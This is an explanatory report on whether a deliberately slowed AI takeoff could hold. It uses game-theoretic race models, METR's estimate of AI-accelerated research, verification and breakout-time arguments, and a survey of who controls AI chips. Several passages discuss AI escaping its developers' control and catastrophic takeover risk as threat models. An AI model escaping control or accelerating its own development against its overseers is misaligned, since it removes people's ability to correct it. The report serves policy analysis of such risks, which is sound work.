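# Whether a slow AI takeoff would be stable, and how much agreement it would need

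## What is a slow takeoff, and what would make one stable?

A takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every task. A slow takeoff lasts many years, while a fast one may last months or less. Some researchers, and the head of at least one leading AI company, want to slow AI progress on purpose so that people have time to learn how to control such systems and decide what they want from them. A common objection is that a deliberately slow takeoff would be unstable, because it would last only as long as nearly every government, company and public agreed to it, and people disagree too much for that.

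People with quite different estimates of the danger want more time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of superintelligence, expects human extinction if researchers build it with anything like today's methods (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025, *The Problem*). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is far more hopeful. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels, spent on making models do what their developers intend, could greatly reduce the risk. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes on this subject for himself, calls the ability to hold AI back when safety requires it "capability restraint".

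### Where AI progress comes from

Developers can make AI more capable by using more compute, the computing power that trains and runs a model, measured in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP). They can also find methods that achieve the same ability with less compute, which is called algorithmic progress. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, treats overall capability as the product of the two, called "effective compute" in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). A developer that trains on twice as many chips, with methods that need half the compute, has four times the effective compute it had before.

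Until recently, human researchers found nearly all of the better methods for building AI. Once AI systems do a large share of that work, a loop can form in which better AI speeds up research and faster research yields better AI. Very rapid progress of this kind is called an intelligence explosion, or recursive self-improvement. Two obstacles could keep the loop from speeding up that much. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each new one takes more work than the last. Testing new ideas also requires chips, which take time to manufacture. The outcome depends on whether the supply of AI labour grows fast enough to overcome both obstacles.

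### Slow by nature and slow by choice

The vocabulary of takeoffs became widely known through Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, describes the book as a packaging of arguments that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, and others had been making for years. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by the clock. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. Bostrom also wrote the speed of a takeoff as a fraction:

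rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The ratio of optimisation power to recalcitrance is small if the system is very hard to improve or if people hold back their effort.

Most of the early debate was about how long a takeoff would take. In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed judging its speed by growth in the world economy. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes his definition, under which a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, against roughly 3% in recent decades, so even a slow takeoff in this sense would be the fastest economic growth in history. "Slow"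 here means growth without a sudden jump, which doesn't necessarily give people much time. Christiano expected this smoother growth but still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, while Yudkowsky expected something much more abrupt. Both were predicting how the technology would develop, and neither prediction depended on people agreeing to anything.

Many people still rely on this kind of natural slowness. *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, February 2026) suggests that people who worry little about catastrophe often expect human-level AI very soon, and then a long wait before it transforms the physical world. To measure the disagreement, Cotra proposes asking how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI took over all their intellectual work.

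The objection about agreement applies only to a takeoff that people keep slow on purpose. A slowdown is any deliberate reduction in the pace of AI progress, and a pause is a slowdown that temporarily stops progress. A company can't go faster than the technology allows, but it can break a promise to go slowly. Defection means speeding up, openly or in secret, after agreeing to go slowly.

### How fast AI is moving now

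The faster AI would otherwise advance, the more deliberate restraint a slow takeoff would take. The best recent evidence on that speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data about released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025. Faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. METR tentatively guesses that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

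The doubling is an uncertain estimate. Lorica notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. The tasks mostly have clear right answers, unlike much real work. Outsiders also cannot check the whole case, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. There is other evidence of acceleration, though. In April, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found strong evidence of it on three of four measures. Epoch AI attributed that earlier acceleration to reasoning models, a new type of model, rather than to AI doing research.

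Cotra explains why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change inside the company. Suppose compute contributes growth at rate c and algorithmic progress contributes at rate a, so that overall progress runs at c + a. If overall progress doubles while compute grows as before, algorithmic progress has to supply c + 2a, which is 2 + c/a times its old rate. That is three times the old rate if the two contributions were equal to start with, and two and a half times if algorithms had contributed twice as much as compute. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.

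Researchers' labour, in turn, is only one ingredient of algorithmic progress, because ideas have to be tested in experiments. In a simple model where labour and experimental compute matter equally, doubling the output with the same compute takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones are used up. Taking this into account, Cotra estimates a speed-up of perhaps ten times for each researcher today. Anthropic's staff, asked informally, say about twelve. Cotra stresses that the true figure could be well above or below ten, and the equal-weights model is plainly a simplification. But whatever the overall acceleration due to AI, the acceleration of the researchers has to be larger.

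Forecasters' assessments of AI progress changed quickly in 2026. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by the AI Futures Project, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%.

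All of them now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027, meaning, roughly, AI good enough that a company would choose it alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also put the chance of superintelligence before 2028, meaning AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks, at 35–65%. Their simpler methods, such as extending the recent trend in a straight line, mostly give dates for the AI researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These forecasts don't independently confirm METR's report, because that report was the biggest single reason for the change. The group's previous model has also just failed badly, so they should not be very sure of the repaired one. Lifland and colleagues more or less concede this when they call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary.

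Still, the forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Progress could also slow on its own if chips for experiments run short, or if gains on tidy benchmarks don't carry over to messier work. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Amodei, who sees the unredacted data, wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. It now looks like a takeoff would last many years only if people chose to slow it down.

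### Three tests of stability

A slowdown is stable if it continues because no actor able to end it gains by doing so, and if it survives shocks and new technology. An arrangement would have to pass three tests:

1. No actor capable of building the most advanced AI gains by speeding up.
2. Others see cheating in time to do something about it.
3. The arrangement survives political and technical change.

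An actor's net gain from speeding up is the revenue or military advantage of getting ahead, minus the risk that its own AI escapes control and any penalty the others impose. A company might keep to a slow pace because it fears losing control of its own AI, or because it expects a fine larger than the lead is worth. Either reason is enough for stability, but goodwill alone is not if the leaders would still gain by changing their minds. The others can only punish a defection they notice, so when stability relies on penalties, whether an actor gains by speeding up also depends on whether it can cheat undetected.

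How soon is soon enough depends on the breakout time, which is how long a defector would need to reach a decisive lead. Roughly, the requirement is:

time to detect + time to respond < breakout time

If inspectors need six months to notice a hidden project and governments need three more to act, the arrangement is safe only if breakout takes longer than nine months. Verification, meaning the inspections and technical measures parties use to check on each other, shortens the time needed to detect a project. AI that does research shortens the time needed for breakout. If Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speed-up is right, a secret project with comparable AI would do ten months of researchers' work in every month it stayed hidden, though it would still have to obtain the chips for its experiments.

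Time can also destabilize an agreement. Governments change, and a new one may not value what the last one signed. Technology changes too. Suppose inspectors monitor every site with more than a few thousand chips, and algorithmic progress halves the compute needed for a dangerous model every year. A project that needed 100,000 chips at the start would need about 100 after ten years, too few for its site to be monitored. A slowdown can also build up an overhang, a stock of unused chips or methods that would let progress jump once restraint ended. The longer everyone complies, the more tempting the overhang makes it to defect.

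### The argument that nearly everyone must agree

Stated as a chain of premises, the objection runs:

1. Several actors can build advanced AI.
2. Each of them gains by going faster.
3. One fast actor ends the slow pace for all.
4. So a slow takeoff is stable only if nearly all of them agree to it.
5. People disagree too deeply about AI to reach such an agreement.

If all five are true, a deliberately slow takeoff will not be stable. In this argument, near-universal agreement means consent by almost every actor able to build the most advanced AI or to help others build it. These actors are companies and states, and their number may grow because a slow pace gives latecomers time to catch up. The general public's consent is not required, but the public matters because it can replace a government that signed or stop one from signing.

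The step to premise 4 assumes that actors must consent to holding back. Premises 1 to 3 imply only that nearly every capable actor has to hold back, and a few powerful states might be able to force the rest to do so or deny them chips. Premise 2 is stronger than the argument needs, because one capable actor that gains by racing is enough to cause the trouble, even if all the others would rather wait.

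Versions of this reasoning are old. According to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, people who feared extinction from AI historically dismissed the idea of actively slowing it down, and in the essay's half-joking account of their conversations, they balk at the coordination it would take. Ben Goertzel, a veteran researcher on human-level AI, attacked Amodei's call for a slower pace within days of its publication. Goertzel analyses it through the conflict between individual and group selection, or between what benefits each member of a group and what benefits the group as a whole. This is close to premise 2, put in evolutionary terms.

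In *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a broader claim about instability. He considers plans for a world with superintelligence in which AIs do not end up in charge, and finds each of them either worse than letting the AIs take over or "severely unstable". He concludes that nobody should build superintelligence at all. But a permanent refusal to build would also have to be stable, holding against anyone who wanted to go ahead.

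Some advocates of a slowdown accept many of the objection's premises. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small will take many years and that the US lead over China is much shorter than that, so a slowdown likely needs an international deal, such as the AI Futures Project's own Plan A. If China's leaders seem determined to race whatever happens, Lifland would have the United States resume development as slowly as it can without losing, which is consistent with premise 3. Lifland quotes Amodei as calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable"; one of Amodei's reasons is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Lifland disagrees with the objection on premise 5, arguing that an agreement between rivals is hard to get but worth trying very hard for before anyone assumes it is out of reach.

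## Why would developers who prefer a slow pace still race?

Premise 2 of the objection, that each developer gains by going faster, can be true even of developers who would rather everyone slowed down. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from MIRI, describes worried developers as "stuck in a collective action problem". It notes that Elon Musk has indicated he takes part because he believes the race would happen without him. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to show when this kind of reasoning is sound.

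### A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt

Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay on slowing down AI, starts from an ordinary arms race. Each of two players decides whether to build weapons, which costs 1 unit. A player who ends up with more weapons than the other takes everything the other owns, worth 10 units. For two AI developers, A and B, the same rules give these payoffs, with A's first:

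| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
| **A races** | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B holds back, A gets 9 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A loses 1 by racing and 10 by holding back. So A should race whatever B does, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both end up with −1 when they could have had 0 by both holding back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Promises don't solve it, because each developer gains by breaking a promise whether or not the other keeps theirs.

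Grace then adds the danger that powerful AI destroys everything. Suppose that if either player builds it, there is a 50% chance that both lose all 10 units, and otherwise the arms race plays out as before. A player who builds alone ends up with either 9 or −11, an average of −1. If both build, each averages −6.

| | B goes slowly | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes slowly** | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| **A races** | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

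Now A does best by copying B. If B goes slowly, A gets 0 by going slowly and −1 by racing. If B races, A gets −6 by racing and −10 by going slowly. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. It has two Nash equilibria, outcomes where no player gains by changing course alone. In one, both players race, and in the other, which both prefer, they both go slowly.

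They may race anyway if they don't trust each other enough. Let q be the probability, in A's view, that B will go slowly. Holding back is worth −10(1 − q) to A on average, and racing is worth −q − 6(1 − q). Holding back is better when q > 4(1 − q), which means q must be above 80%. In general, restraint pays when:

q > cost of holding back alone / (cost of holding back alone + cost of racing alone)

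Here, if its rival races, a developer does 4 points worse by waiting (−10) than by racing (−6). If its rival waits, it does 1 point worse by racing than by waiting. A developer who is 75% sure that its rival will wait should therefore still race, even though it would wait if it were certain.

The chance of disaster, p, determines which of the two games the players are in. Under Grace's rules, racing alone has an expected value of 9 − 20p, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever p is below 45%. Above that, A does better to hold back if A's confidence that the other player won't race is at least 0.9/p − 1, which is 50% when p is 60% and 20% when p is 75%. Once p passes 90%, racing is a mistake whatever the other player does. Grace made these numbers up, and human extinction would plainly be a loss of more than ten times the cost of building AI, so the exact thresholds mean little. But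 the order in which the games appear as the danger grows doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

### Repetition helps until someone can win for good

Developers choose their pace over and over, and can respond to each other. Suppose the players repeat the prisoner's dilemma above and follow a "grim trigger": both go slowly until one of them races, and from then on both race forever. Let d be how much a player values the next round's payoff compared with this round's. A player who defects gets 9 once and then −1 in every later round, while one who keeps cooperating gets 0 throughout. Cooperation pays if the later losses outweigh the 9, which requires:

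d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

T is the payoff from racing alone, R from both going slowly, and P from both racing. With the payoffs above, d must be at least 9/10.

This only works if the game lasts long enough to punish a defector. Suppose both players value the next round at 0.95 of this one, which is enough for cooperation. If there is also a 10% chance in each round that someone builds superintelligence and the game stops, the next round is worth only 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, and cooperation fails. Racing may also be how a player ends the game, and then nobody can punish the winner. A known end date is even worse, because nobody has a reason to hold back in the last round, so nobody has one in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

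*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, models such an ending. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, and if either accelerates, both suffer a shared loss from the added danger. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the country that gets it first and 20 to the other, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%. Before subtracting the shared loss, that country gains 0.3 × (100 − 20) = 24 by accelerating. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared loss is 10, and in a stag hunt if it is 40.

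In the repeated version, AGI arrives in each round with probability h and ends the game. Until then the countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress: C each if both go slowly, D each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. A grim trigger sustains the slow pace if:

shared cost + (C − D)(1 − h)/h > h × gain from accelerating + (F − D)(1 − h)

With the shared cost of 10, the gain of 24, and interim returns of C = 3, D = 1 and F = 5, cooperation depends on h, the chance that AGI arrives in each round. If h is 10%, the left side is 28 and the right side is 6, so cooperation holds. If h is 50%, the left side is 12 and the right side is 14, so each country does better by defecting. The model keeps h fixed, and Abraham and colleagues leave a changing h to future work. But if AI research is speeding up as METR estimates, h is probably rising, and an agreement that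 would have held a few years ago may no longer hold.

### The "racing to the precipice" model

In these games a developer chooses only whether to race, but real developers also choose how many precautions to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice for n teams racing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ. It picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't care which team succeeds. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad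 as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking, because a team gains relatively little ground by cutting precautions.

Suppose none of the n teams knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level s. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. With enmity e, winning rather than losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is seε/μ. But the team had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50%.

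Armstrong and colleagues also modelled teams that know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes more precautions the more capable it is. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team's choice depends only on its lead over the runner-up (Δ below). It takes just enough risk that trying to overtake it isn't worthwhile, so in a close race it takes almost no precautions.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster at low μ | Chance of disaster at higher μ |
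|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), if μ < en | 0 |
| Its own capability | c/(en − e + 1) | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)), if μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)), if μ < e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

With μ = 2, these formulas give the following chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
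|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity (e) always lowers the risk, and so does a larger μ. More teams usually raise it, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

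More surprisingly, giving teams more information can raise the risk. The risk is never higher when teams know nobody's capability, including their own, than when they know more. It is usually higher when teams also know their rivals' capabilities than when each knows only its own, but there are exceptions. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, for example, the risk is 78% when each knows only its own capability and 67% when all capabilities are public.

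The model leaves out much that matters for a slow takeoff. In the model, someone always builds the AI, so no team can wait or propose an agreement. Any team can also make its AI completely safe by accepting the delay, which is optimistic if nobody yet knows how to make superintelligence safe. And the teams choose only once, so they can't respond later to what they learn about a rival.

### Race models from 2025 and 2026

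In newer models of the AI race, developers can choose how fast to go. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asked how much faster companies go when competing than they would under a common rule. In Gan's model, each of three companies chooses what share of its compute to use for making AI more capable, and keeps that share fixed for the whole takeoff. Going slowly gives safety research time to catch up, but a company that slows alone is less likely to win the commercial prize.

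Gan calculated how much a month's delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over time, for a company to accept the delay. Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough to make up for getting the payoff later. A racing company requires 8.3 points. It needs another 0.5 because it counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates, and 7.5 more because waiting gives rivals a better chance of winning. When the three companies race, they finish the takeoff in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with 69 months and a 6% chance under the common rule.

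Removing the prize competition alone would stretch the takeoff to 55 months and cut the risk to 12%, which is most of the improvement. If each company instead counted all the danger it creates but still competed for the prize, the risk would fall only to 33%. Because the two causes multiply each other, the share attributable to the prize depends on which cause is removed first. Gan averages over both orders and puts it at 65%.

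These figures are mainly illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the prize competition so that the companies would race at the assumed speed. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the prize's average share falls to 44%. The model still shows two effects that are easy to miss. First, when one company slows down alone, its rivals also slow down, but by less, so this achieves much less than a rule for everyone. Second, when safety research improves, companies speed up, which cancels some of the reduction in risk. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk at the old speed would fall from 75% to 63%, but the companies would speed up and the risk would end up at 66%.

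Whether two companies could restrain themselves without a government is the subject of Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model the companies can change speed at any time. Safety research advances at a steady pace, and disaster becomes possible whenever the more advanced company gets ahead of it. A company's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Safety advances at a fraction g of the fastest speed at which a company can develop AI. "Pacing" means advancing no faster than safety does. The outcome depends on the hazard, which is roughly the rate at which disaster strikes if both companies race:

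- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the companies can't sustain pacing.
- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and pacing are equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium, and racing at every stage is not.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that both companies give up by pacing together, so below it both are better off racing than pacing together. The upper cutoff is the growth that a company gives up by slowing down alone. Above it, the danger is great enough that a company is better off slowing for a while even if its rival never stops racing. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

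The middle range is a stag hunt played over time. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that tries pacing against a committed racer earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. So it races, even though both companies would prefer that both pace. A grim trigger can keep them both pacing, because in this range each company's threat to race is credible.

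That threat depends on seeing what the other company is doing. When Fudenberg and Koh let companies hide new models until they deploy them, pacing in the middle range lasts only if the delay is short enough. With a longer delay, a company that cheats can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, has a similar result for companies that can stop but never restart. When the danger is high, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If they can't observe each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first.

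This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more information usually raises the risk. In a single race without an agreement, a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners. But when companies are already keeping to a slow pace and can retaliate, the same knowledge deters cheating. So transparency helps most once there is an agreement to protect, and it may do harm before then.

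### Is AI really an arms race?

Some people argue that AI is a prisoner's dilemma in practice. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes two of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that arms control around superintelligence would be extremely unstable because racing ahead in secret is too easy and the prize is too large. Hunter Ash argues that AI lacks what makes nuclear deterrence work. A country can build nuclear bombs without using them, but in the view of people who fear AGI, building it is the same act as "firing" it. A country that waits and then loses has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

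Grace has long argued the opposite, and says that many companies may be racing even though it doesn't serve their interests. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, imagines rival cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that the others will get the treasure first. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers, so seeing a neighbour pull one in is hardly a reason to do the same. If an uncontrolled AI would destroy its own maker, the winner of the race loses too, and holding back can be in a developer's own interest. In her AI Impacts essay, Grace compares this to not eating sand, which needs no treaty because almost nobody wants to eat it.

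*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* works out when that argument succeeds. Let W be what the winner gains if its AI stays under control, D the size of the loss if it doesn't, and p the chance that it doesn't. If neither side builds, nothing changes and both get 0. Against a rival that waits, racing pays (1 − p)W − pD on average. The game is therefore a stag hunt, and no longer a prisoner's dilemma, when:

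p > W / (W + D)

If doom is as bad as winning is good, p has to exceed 50%, as Ash assumes. If doom is nine times as bad, p only has to exceed 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, 1%. The condition doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race.

But a stag hunt only makes restraint possible, and each side still has to trust the other. The essay assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good, and that both sides have an equal chance if both race. On those assumptions, holding back pays if a player's confidence in the other is above (1 − p)W/(pD). Exactly at the essay's threshold this comes to 100%. For other cases it gives:

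| How bad doom is compared with how good winning is | 5% chance of doom | 20% chance of doom | 60% chance of doom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally large | race regardless | race regardless | 67% |
| 9 times as large | race regardless | 44% | 7% |
| 99 times as large | 19% | 4% | under 1% |

Fear of losing doesn't change which game the players are in, but it does raise how confident a player must be that the rival will also go slow. With a 20% chance of doom that is nine times as bad as winning is good, a player needs to be 44% confident. If they think losing to the rival would be as bad as doom, they need to be 80% confident. So Aschenbrenner and Ash have a point about how frightening it is to be left behind, but that is more an argument for strong verification than proof that an agreement can't work.

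*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) raises a harder objection to Grace's view. In its model, two players decide when to deploy AGI, and the loser gets close to nothing. A catastrophe would hit both equally, whoever caused it. A player that expects its rival to deploy anyway faces the same catastrophe whether or not it waits, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect its decision. Greater danger therefore doesn't slow the race, and only makes more of the deployments bad bets. Tan expects that smaller disasters along the way wouldn't deter the players either.

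The same cancellation happens in the philosophy teacher's payoffs. If the rival is racing, racing beats waiting by (1 − p)W, which doesn't depend on D. Tan's argument applies once the other player is racing, while Grace's applies when the other might wait. Tan draws the same contrast with Abraham and colleagues, who model countries choosing before the race begins. Since companies are already racing, Tan's case looks closer to the present. But the players could still leave the race together if each could check that the other had stopped. Tan also suggests changing the payoffs, either with a heavy liability that falls only on whoever deploys unsafe AI, and so doesn't cancel out, or with a promise to share the prize, which makes coming second less frightening.

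The cancellation also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If the loser's AI could escape control too, or if competition makes both sides careless, then holding back lowers the risk even while the rival races. Grace built a model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. In one case, an uncontrolled AI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts all its effort into speed and would use its victory somewhat worse. Spending everything on safety then means certain defeat, but it is still the best choice, because a safer win by the rival is better than a careless win of one's own. Grace says these models probably aren't very good, and the result depends heavily on how much safety work spreads to rivals.

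Other critics of racing doubt that each side can treat the other's choice as fixed. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), advocates of racing may overestimate the benefits of winning, and racing makes opponents more likely to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if, as advocates assume, superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states care above all about survival, then a race risks war between great powers as well as loss of control. They call the situation a "trust dilemma" and conclude that cooperation is achievable.

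Much therefore depends on what the people in charge believe, and they may not weigh outcomes as a careful philosopher would. One commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that superintelligence could be the difference between dying of old age and living indefinitely. A leader who thinks that way may value winning nearly as much as they fear doom, which puts them in the top row of the table. If they also think that doom is very unlikely and that the winner would gain more than the loser lost, even a race by both sides looks better to them than a pause, and there is no shared preference for going slowly to build on.

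A difference in beliefs can also start a race that one side doesn't want. Suppose two leaders both think doom would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, but one puts the probability of doom at 20% and the other at 5%. The more worried leader would wait if at least 44% confident that the other would wait too. The less worried leader races regardless, and if the more worried one knows this, both race. With more developers, it is more likely that at least one is optimistic enough to go ahead, a problem philosophers call the unilateralist's curse.

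## How many actors could break a slowdown?

Premise 3 of the objection is that one fast actor ends the slow pace for everyone. That depends on the actor. Any government or company could refuse to sign an agreement, but to break a slowdown it would have to build more capable AI than the agreement allows, or help someone else do so. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, the chips used for most AI work, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. By late 2025, the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. That would be enough for 200 clusters of 100,000, but a few companies hold most of the chips.

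### Who could race today

Five American developers had the most compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1 million, and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, 0.6 million. Some of these estimates are rough, and DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

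Together the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Ownership is more concentrated, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle holding 71% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from companies like these, and their suppliers could in principle stop either of them from racing by ending the rental.

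The other serious contenders are Chinese. Poleg, in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the compute used to train frontier models. Every model at the very frontier since 2023 has been American, and the best Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months (ranging from four to 14) on Epoch AI's combined index of AI ability. China also has far fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total. That implies China has the equivalent of roughly 2 million H100s, not much more than OpenAI alone.

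Even fewer firms can make the chips. Nvidia designed the chips that supply about two thirds of the world's AI compute. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading-edge chips, including Nvidia's. It also controls almost all the advanced packaging that joins a chip to its memory, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of that memory. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Huawei's separate supply chain in China accounted for about 6% of AI chips in 2025.

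These suppliers don't build frontier models, but they could break a slowdown by selling to someone who does. They could also help enforce one. If TSMC refused to supply a defector, the defector would have only the chips it already had, smuggled chips, and whatever Huawei could spare.

| Actor | How it could break a slowdown | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| US or Chinese government | Start a national project, or let its companies race | Nobody, short of force or severe economic pressure |
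| Frontier developer | Train a more capable model | Its government, or the owner of its rented chips |
| Cloud company | Rent chips to a racer | Its government |
| Chip designer or manufacturer | Sell chips to a racer | Its government, or a supplier further up the chain |
| Most other countries | Host a racer's data centres | The countries that control the supply of chips |

So only the American and Chinese governments' consent is indispensable. The blogger Scott Alexander takes this view furthest in *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay on the AI Futures Project's proposal. He writes that all the relevant chip companies and factories are in the United States, China or their "client states", and that other countries' consent "isn't strictly necessary". "Client states" is a blunt term for Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which have their own interests. Still, several American allies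 already restrict exports of chipmaking equipment alongside the United States. Barnett also thinks that the two powers could plausibly build an agreement and bring in their allies, but warns that this gets harder if more countries develop advanced AI or fewer of them align with either side.

### Ten promises or two

A slowdown is harder to sustain the more actors are indispensable to it, because all of them have to comply. If each of n actors complies with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that all of them do is rⁿ. When r is 0.95, this is 0.86 for three actors and 0.60 for ten. For ten actors to have a 90% chance of all complying, each would have to be about 99% reliable.

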